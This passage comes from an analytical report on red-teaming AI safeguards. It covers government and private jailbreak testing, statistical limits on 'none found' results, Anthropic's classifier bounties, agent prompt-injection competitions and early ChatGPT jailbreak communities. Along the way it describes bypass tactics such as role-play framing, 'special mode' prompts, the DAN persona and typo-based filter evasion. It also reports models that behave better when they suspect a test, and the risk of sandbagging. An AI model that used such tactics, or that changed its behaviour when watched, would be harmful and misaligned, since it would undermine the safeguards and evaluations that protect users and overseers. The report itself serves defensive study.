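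The two results are compatible. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, which OpenAI had good reason to defend against. UK AISI wrote new attacks and adjusted them to what it saw inside the safeguards. UK AISI also tested earlier versions, and OpenAI had worked on blocking the jailbreaks it found by the time FAR.AI began testing. Nobody has tested how much of the difference comes from access and how much from skill or timing.

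The reasons access speeds up the work are fairly clear. OpenAI's labels let testers learn from failed attacks, as did the classifier scores that Anthropic shared with the two institutes. The monitor's written reasoning also shows why it flagged an attack, and the policy text shows what the company allows and forbids. In the ChatGPT Agent tests, OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that UK AISI could attack the others separately. Testers could compare the answers they got from jailbreaks with those from a version without refusals, because a jailbreak that yields only vague or wrong answers is of little use to an attacker.

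Some findings depended on this help. OpenAI writes that UK AISI uncovered failures that malicious users, without the same access and expertise, would have found much harder to discover. It doesn't list them, but the universal jailbreaks against its monitoring system are the most likely candidates, since the testers could read the monitor's reasoning. The configuration flaws probably depended less on this help, because they were in the product itself, where a patient outsider might have found them. CAISI's attack worked on the version the public was using.

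The testers' special access makes it hard to interpret how long they took to find a jailbreak. One that takes a UK AISI expert six hours with a view of the safeguards could take a criminal weeks without it. But a criminal can keep trying long after the institute's limited time runs out. Developers can reasonably treat a jailbreak that needed inside information as less urgent, but not as harmless, since an outsider may find the same weakness by trial and error.

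### Changing versions and selected results

Even good testers are limited by what they are given to examine and how long they have access to it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of new releases and the rising cost of computing are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate models. After the 2025 tests, OpenAI concluded that ongoing work with outside testers can go deeper than a single round before launch.

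Testers often examine a different version from the one the public gets. This is partly because any fix made after the last test creates a version that nobody outside the company has attacked. After UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 and reported a universal jailbreak, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The institute tried to check the final version but, according to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented it. The public therefore has no independent finding on whether the fixes worked.

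Developers may also give testers an early version of the model itself. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card of November 2026, thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of the underlying model. That version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Such a difference is fairly harmless in a test of dangerous abilities, because the result would tend to overstate the risk. But a test of safeguards on an early version can miss weaknesses in the released model, since later changes can introduce new weaknesses as well as remove old ones.

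The developer usually decides what the public learns. The GPT-5.6 system card summarises a longer internal report and omits, among other things, details that could help attackers. In it, OpenAI states that it dealt with all of the private organisations' findings, but not how many there were or how serious they were. The card also omits the number of jailbreaks UK AISI found and the number of testing rounds. OpenAI did disclose that UK AISI had succeeded every time, which suggests that government testers can get bad news into a company's report.

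The testers' own publications supply only some of the missing information. UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers improve their systems. Neither purpose requires it to tell customers which product is weakest, and its comparison of the ten-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks doesn't name the systems.

Some published scores also measure less than they seem to. In a test of prompt injections hidden in connected services, such as an email account, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000. OpenAI used known attacks in that test, so the perfect score mainly shows that a harder test is needed. On a stronger set of attacks aimed at web search and other tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910.

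### Evaluation awareness

Testers also have to check whether the model considers that it may be in a test, which UK AISI tracks in its tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the institute, reports that many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is being tested or changing its behaviour.

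The problem is worst for tests of a model's own conduct. Researchers put the model in a situation where it could deceive its users or sabotage its work, and watch what it does. If it behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves at other times. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the test scenarios and then generally behaved unusually well (Tangermann, *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*).

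How often a model mentions being tested is only a rough measure of how often it notices. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.6 system card acknowledges that the newer model may have noticed less often, or just as often without writing it down. In UK AISI's sabotage tests, the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.2% and 9%. These figures depend heavily on the scenario, so they cannot be used to rank different companies' models.

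Jailbreak tests are much less affected by a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the tester plays the attacker. These tests check whether an attacker can get dangerous help from the system, so the model's motives hardly matter. If a jailbreak produces accurate instructions for an attack, the weakness is real whether or not the model suspected a test. The classifiers are separate systems, so the main model's suspicion affects them only through what that model writes.

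Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, casts more doubt on a report that testers found no jailbreak than on a report that they found one. A model might refuse because the request looks like a test, then comply when a real user sends something more natural. Testers can reduce this risk by making their requests realistic, which attackers do anyway. A model may also play along because it takes the scenario for fiction, in which case the test exaggerates the danger.

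Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, can also affect jailbreak tests indirectly. Developers decide how strong the safeguards need to be partly by testing what a model can do without them. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that a model could sandbag these tests. The developer might then release a dangerous model with weak protection. Apollo looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.6 Sol by giving it a reason to answer questions wrongly, and the model's accuracy did not fall.

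Prompt injection tests fall between the two, because the tester is again an adversary but the result depends on the model's judgement about which text to trust. An OpenAI study from November 2026 suggests that knowing about a test can change that judgement. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respected warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from real programming work. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

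All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. When they correctly guessed that it concerned warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was checking their resistance to prompt injection, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and only six models were tested. Still, if a model that expects an injection becomes more suspicious of everything it reads, a prompt injection test could make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

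Developers are trying to make tests look more like real use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write its own version of the last reply, and counted how often these replies broke OpenAI's rules. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates typically differed from the real rates by a factor of about 1.2. The method predicts well how a model will treat ordinary users, but it doesn't replace red-teaming, because past conversations contain few attacks by people who have studied the new model's defences. Agents can also still detect that something is wrong if the simulated replies from their tools are inconsistent.

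### The US government's 30 days

In June 2026 the United States created a new route for government testing through Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Taft summarizes the procedure in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Federal agencies are to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

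The length of the period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though summaries often describe the rule as 30 days before release. The partners get it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so the public may have to wait longer.

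The government does not plan to publish the details of the evaluation framework it discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic, and AI safety advocates object. A Semafor columnist shares some of their concern, pointing out that nobody approves medicines or checks car safety by secret methods. But he thinks the critics expect too much of the framework, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In his view, its real purpose is to give the government a head start on new abilities for attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

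Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models on published ones and attackers could learn from them. This applies much less to the threshold for a covered model, or to what happens if the government finds a serious problem. Publishing those would let outsiders judge whether the review has any effect.

For jailbreaks, a larger limitation is that the order's tests measure how well a model can hack, not how easily an attacker could get past its safeguards. The vetting would also apply only to the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper AI software, according to a Politico report that Semafor cites.

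## How the number of attempts changes what is found

Testing before release covers only a small sample of the prompts a model will face. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while language models in public use process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen many times after release, even if the model and its safeguards stay the same.

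### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a share p of all requests gets past a model's safeguards, and testers send n requests chosen at random. The chance that none of them gets through is (1 − p)^n. When none does, statisticians commonly take the highest plausible failure rate to be the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. They call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

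If 100,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. In a billion requests, that still allows up to 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion requests, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

A small red team can miss a weakness that the public is almost certain to find. If one attack in 10,000 works, a team that makes 500 independent attempts has only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, so it will probably report that it found nothing. If the public makes 300,000 independent attempts, with no more skill than the team, the chance that all of them fail is about one in ten trillion.

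### Why real attempts are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. But attackers learn from refusals, so their later attempts tend to be better than their first ones. They also share what works, and once someone posts a jailbreak in an online community, others can use it without having to search for one. The calculations therefore underestimate attackers' chance of success.

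Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the developer. If 300,000 people paste in the same well-known prompt and a classifier already blocks it, together they test little more than one person would. Developers can close accounts and update classifiers in response to early attempts, which makes later ones less likely to succeed.

The rule of three also requires the tests to be a random sample of the requests that the model will later receive. Passing 100,000 everyday prompts is weak evidence that a model will resist determined attackers, who send very different prompts. Passing 100,000 skilled attacks is much stronger evidence, but the formula gives the same bound in both cases. The number of tests therefore means little unless the developer also describes how the testers chose them.

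### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate rare failures before any have occurred. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but an ordinary test sends each prompt once and records a pass or a failure. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a prompt produces a dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. If a model refuses a prompt 199 times out of 200, an ordinary test will almost always record a pass, but the prompt's elicitation probability is 0.5%.

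Jones and colleagues then focus on the most dangerous prompts. The worst prompt in a set of 1,000 roughly shows what one prompt in a thousand can do. A set of 100,000 will usually contain something worse, and the method estimates how much worse. It converts each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the most dangerous prompts, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of n. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts they expect in real use.

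To check the forecasts, the researchers picked 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each one. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results for up to 90,000 others. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that a Claude model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, because this takes much less computation than generating full answers.

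The forecasts were fairly accurate. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse forecasts. Across all the models and test sizes, their forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 counts as close if the truth is 1 in 100. But the method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model too early.

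In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote full answers to 10,000 prompts, and Jones and colleagues checked whether each contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

Their experiments also showed that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. A developer who investigated only the prompts that often succeeded would find nothing to fix.

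The method can also help red teams decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that wrote fewer but better ones. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed more than a hundredfold.

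The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, still far fewer than billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and did not study attackers who adapt. A developer can use the method to estimate how much worse a known kind of attack becomes as the number of prompts grows, but not to predict new kinds of attack.

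### An invited bounty and a public demonstration

Anthropic's early work on safety classifiers comes closest to a direct comparison between invited testers and the public. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers on examples that a language model had written from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

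Anthropic first tested a prototype in an invitation-only bug bounty. It chose 405 of 800 applicants and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had to find a single jailbreak that made the model answer all ten, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes. None of the 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report showed one that got more than five answered.

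In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration with eight levels online for a week and let anyone attack it. Each level had a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on its website, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and substantially change the jailbreak for some questions.

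| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 13,960, of whom 339 passed at least one level |
| Estimated hours | About 4,720 | Over 10,000, including about 3,700 by the 339 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who passed every question | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus 1 borderline |

The public's success may not have been due to its numbers. A footnote to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* gives a total of 13,960 users, but only 339 got past even one question. Those 339 spent fewer hours on the task than the bounty's active participants did. Chance could also explain why the public found one universal jailbreak and the bounty participants found none. If participants find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a bounty of 4,720 hours will end without one about 28%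 of the time.

The two systems also differed. The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic appears to have run the demonstration with an improved version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues replayed attacks from the bounty against classifiers built with the improved method, fewer got through than with the prototype, even though a looser filter should be easier to get past. This is only weak evidence that the newer version was stronger, because the bounty's participants had designed their attacks for the prototype.

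An automated grader also told participants in the demonstration immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to pass, whereas bounty participants usually had one retry after learning which of their answers had passed. A criminal would get no such feedback and might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have investigated the most persistent users and blocked their methods.

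Taken alone, the demonstration is better evidence that the amount of testing matters. If Anthropic had stopped it after five days, the company would have reported a clean result for a system that four people were about to beat. However, Anthropic also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted more skilled participants.

The bounty's result of zero universal jailbreaks also depended on what Anthropic counted. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had benefited from a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic excluded the report because the classifier itself had worked. This is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text.

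Success also depended on the question. Under the bounty's standard, which required half of the expected details, participants got answers to the easiest question in more than 30 reports and to the hardest in only four. Many of the best-scoring reports succeeded by exploiting the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to contain the expected details.

Sharma and colleagues point out that an attacker may need many successes. In a simplified model, they gave an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process. The chance of getting ten such answers in a row is about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes the need to be lucky at every step. However, they assumed that the steps are independent, and an attacker who can retry a failed step will have a better chance than 0.6%.

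### What later classifiers achieved

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four later systems in similar bounties. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design, which used two separate classifiers. Four were universal and took 27 hours on average to find. Anthropic then tried a single classifier that reads each answer together with the prompt, which makes disguised language easier to recognise. Testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and the only universal one took 100 hours to find. Another version uses less computation by sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Testers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against it, none of them universal.

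The system that Anthropic built for everyday use did best. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on it, and found one high-risk vulnerability, which was not universal. On real traffic, it refused 0.05% of requests and the old design refused 0.073%, so it did not beat the old design by refusing more. It refused slightly more than the single classifier (0.038%) and the two-stage version (0.036%), which may explain part of its lead over them.

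These counts are small, so the ranking is less certain than it looks from the rates. If the newest system were as weak as the old design, testers would find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The newest system is probably stronger, but the bounty results don't prove it.

Who does the testing can matter more than the number of queries. Participants in the bounty made 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak in the cheaper two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find one, though it took a lot of effort and automated tools.

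### Competitions to hijack AI agents

Public competitions can produce more attempts than most red teams could make alone. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI held one against AI agents in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, participants tried to make a shopping assistant buy a gun after it had been told its user was 14 years old. Zou and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that the agents ran on 22 leading language models, including several that their developers had not yet released. The organisers hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes.

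In a study by Zou and colleagues, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI models misbehave. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and participants got every model to produce every kind of behaviour they were asked to cause. Direct attacks in the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1%. A test that covers only the chat window could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

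The results also show that attackers gain a lot by reusing each other's work. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, they got models to break their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten attempts the figure approached 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the competition. These attacks were already known to work, so a beginner would do worse, but an attacker with a good collection needs very few attempts.

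Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. One template that participants found required them to replace only the harmful task. It worked on 58% of behaviours with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with models from Cohere and Meta. The attempts relevant to a new model therefore include some that people made against competing models before it existed.

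A later competition covered only indirect prompt injection and also required, in nearly every scenario, that the agent's final reply to the user not reveal that anything had gone wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

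These low rates are for single attempts, and an attacker can make many. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 600 for a 95% chance of at least one success at a rate of 0.5%, and about 34 at 8.5%. The developer of the more robust model has much more time to notice the attack, but an attacker who can send hundreds of emails still has a good chance of succeeding.

The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes should have become rarer towards the end. But the steady rise does not prove that they kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and counted a reworded attack as another success.

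Participants also had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the conversation leading up to the attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in practice.

### FAR.AI's random and expert-guided searches

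FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much test results depend on how testers choose their attempts. In summer 2026, Timm and colleagues tested each model with 1,000 attacks that a program had randomly assembled from their 67 building blocks, and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had assembled by hand.

Timm and colleagues could test each attack on up to 72 harmful requests in each of the five domains. Running every attack on all of them would have been too expensive, so they screened the attacks first. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain only if it succeeded on at least four. The remaining attacks then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests. Those that did went on to the full set, where they had to reach a 75% success rate.

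| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The expert's choices made a much bigger difference than extra attempts would have. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more successfully, as the domains where random attacks did best were also those where the expert's attacks did best.

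A short random test would have been enough to find a universal jailbreak in a weakly protected model. At the rates Timm and colleagues observed, 46 random attacks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one in Grok 4.5, and 165 would have had the same chance in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testers need large numbers of attempts mainly for well-protected models, where successes are rare.

The costs in the table are what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in hacking, the model's cheapest domain. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate, which discounts near-duplicate attacks and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. That estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending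 on the domain. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where the expert's attacks had produced ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

These prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Many of the 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 share building blocks, so they are not all separate weaknesses. The comparison still matters to defenders because an attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can take the same request to Grok 4.5.

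### What "none found" means

None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so about 300,000 of these could be universal jailbreaks without contradicting the result. The 500 expert-guided attacks make such a large number less plausible, but they cannot be added to the 1,000 in the formula because the red-teamer did not choose them at random.

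Timm and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate the figure of $14,200. If at most 0.3% of random attacks work, an attacker will have to test more than 300 of them on average, and $14,200 is the minimum average cost of doing so. An attacker who is lucky or uses another kind of search could pay less.

Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model's replies because running them for every request and every model would have cost too much. These methods can be particularly effective where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI also tested only conversations, not agents that use tools.

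Grading errors are a less likely explanation for the zero counts. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample of 600 attempts that its staff had labelled by hand, so the counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be too low. But 200 of those attempts were on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the staff found no successful jailbreaks among them after a second review.

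When one testing method finds no universal jailbreak, that is little evidence that another method will also find none. FAR.AI also ran its full set of attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, although UK AISI had developed one in six hours, before OpenAI's last updates to the safeguards. The two groups' results on GPT-5.6 Sol differ in the same way. A developer can fairly cite FAR.AI's result as evidence that low-effort combinations of public techniques no longer work reliably on its model. To learn how the model holds up against an attacker who is prepared to spend a week on it, the developer would need a test by skilled people who adapt their attacks.

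## Jailbreaks found by users on live systems

In ChatGPT's early days, people with no special training could find jailbreaks, but a fairly small group of enthusiasts did much of the work of refining them. Many others reused what the enthusiasts had posted.

### ChatGPT's first days

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the end of the day, users had found several ways around its refusals, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected them in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Some users presented a forbidden request as a story, a poem or acting. Others told the model that it was in a special mode in which the usual rules did not apply. One user asked ChatGPT how to get around such safeguards, and it suggested several methods. *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022), published on 4 December, presented the search for jailbreaks as a game in which players try to get ideas for crimes from the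 model.

Mowshowitz thought that safeguards like ChatGPT's were futile, because if a model has a dangerous ability, somebody will find a way to use it. UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, which supports his view, but some systems now take experts hours to break, which is enough to put off a casual user.

On 5 December another blogger retested a number of the jailbreaks posted that week by asking how to hotwire a car, and published the results as *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*. Several worked, though not every time. A short command to switch modes had worked the day before but now failed, while a longer version still worked. The blogger could not reproduce another method, possibly because OpenAI had already patched it. A third seemed unnecessary, since a direct question could produce the same information. Users had also prompted ChatGPT to act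 as if it could browse the web, but a reader pointed out that it was inventing the pages. A screenshot of a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the method works reliably or that the answer is correct.

### Who attacked the models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023. They approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, a professional security tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Half had a postgraduate degree, including eight with a doctorate, so they were not typical users. Still, the attacks required only ordinary language, and two interviewees had no education beyond high school.

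Most of these users attacked models in their own time, mainly out of curiosity or for fun. Many were also worried about AI. One wanted to show people that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have the technology under control. Others hoped for attention on social media or a job in the field.

One interviewee estimated that "at most like a dozen people on Twitter" were active in the first few weeks. The community soon grew, but this one person's impression suggests that much of the early work came from very few people. A member of one professional red team told Inie and colleagues that the team had begun with an academic framework, then started over and copied what Twitter users were doing.

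The interviewees all described their intentions as harmless, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that criminals would be unlikely to admit to harmful ones. They deliberately studied people who shared their methods openly, so their findings don't apply to people who search for jailbreaks in private.

### A year of shared jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed record of this early period. They gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. They classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

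Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those shared only one. But 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most prolific account posted 36 over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they appeared.

The 28 persistent accounts were only 3.5% of those that shared jailbreaks, but they contributed about 18% of the collection, so a few people did much of the sustained refining. The much larger group of accounts that posted only once contributed up to 45%. The exact number of people is uncertain because one person can have several accounts.

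Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 "communities", or sets of similarly worded prompts. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one prompt into another, linked sufficiently similar prompts, and used an algorithm to find closely connected sets. About 90% of the sets had fewer than nine prompts, and on average these small sets lasted 42 days and came from two accounts. The 11 largest averaged 208 days and 24 accounts. Many of the prompts were therefore variations on a few ideas. The best known, DAN ("do anything now"), told ChatGPT to play a character without rules.

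Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further, but their tests support this only modestly. Prompts from the largest sets succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample of 129 less popular ones. Sixteen of the less popular prompts worked more than 95% of the time, so a developer who blocked only the popular jailbreaks would have missed many effective ones.

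### How long the prompts kept working

Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the jailbreak prompts on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 to see whether they kept working. They used 390 questions about subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, and asked each question five times with every prompt.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success without a jailbreak | Average success with a jailbreak | Success with the best jailbreak |
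|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The success rate without a jailbreak was high because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 usually answered anyway. Jailbreaks had a much bigger effect on requests for help with fraud, raising the success rate in March from 0.7% to 63.2%. They slightly lowered the success rate for political lobbying, because some of the jailbreak prompts gave the model a role unrelated to politics.

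The same prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, so people had months to use them. One of the five most effective had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked on ChatGPT for all of that time.

In November most of the prompts stopped working. Shen and colleagues then combined some of the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as "What is 1 + 1?", and GPT-3.5 refused to answer those too. They suspected that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the question.

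Users can easily get around a safeguard like this if it depends too much on wording. When Shen and colleagues added typing errors to 5% of the words, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%. With errors in 10% of the words, the best prompt succeeded 85.7% of the time. They usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's previous success rate. OpenAI's update had made it harder to paste in a prompt unchanged and have it work, but it did much less to stop users who were willing to edit one.

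Some users also tried to hide their jailbreaks from developers. One set of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found posts asking others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. The researchers saw these prompts because they had joined the Discord servers, but their total of 1,405 prompts leaves out any that people kept to themselves or shared only in private messages.

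### What novices can do

Collections of posted jailbreaks don't show how often people try and fail. To study this, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaks at five or less out of ten, and the researchers classed them as novices and the other half as experts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with no limit on the number of attempts.

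Of the 46 novices, 39 started by asking directly for the story, which never worked, and 21 then made small changes to the request, which didn't work either. Only 11 experts asked directly. The experts got detailed answers more often and were more likely to succeed in several ways, while some novices never succeeded.

The novices' prompts were more varied, however. Most of the experts (41 of the 46) imitated published jailbreaks, which may have narrowed their thinking. Some novices presented the request as a way to protect someone from harm, a strategy that Yu and colleagues had not seen in 448 jailbreaks collected from the internet. Everyone who used this strategy succeeded at least once. A large number of novices can therefore find strategies that experts overlook, even if each novice is less likely to succeed.

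Half of each group could also ask ChatGPT to help them write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference. A fully automated approach did much better. When Yu and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise 766 of the participants' failed prompts, 729 eventually worked.

These results show that beginners could jailbreak an early chatbot, though the task was fairly mild. Participants rated their own expertise, and few of the experts gave themselves eight or more. The study is weak evidence about whether a beginner could get help with a biological weapon from a model protected by modern classifiers.

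### Tactics in ordinary conversations

Users also attack models without posting about it or taking part in a study. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and other institutions searched two large collections of real chatbot conversations for such attacks. They selected about 16,850 prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and that also got harmful answers from a model with light safety training. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then used GPT-4 to search the full set for those tactics and new ones.

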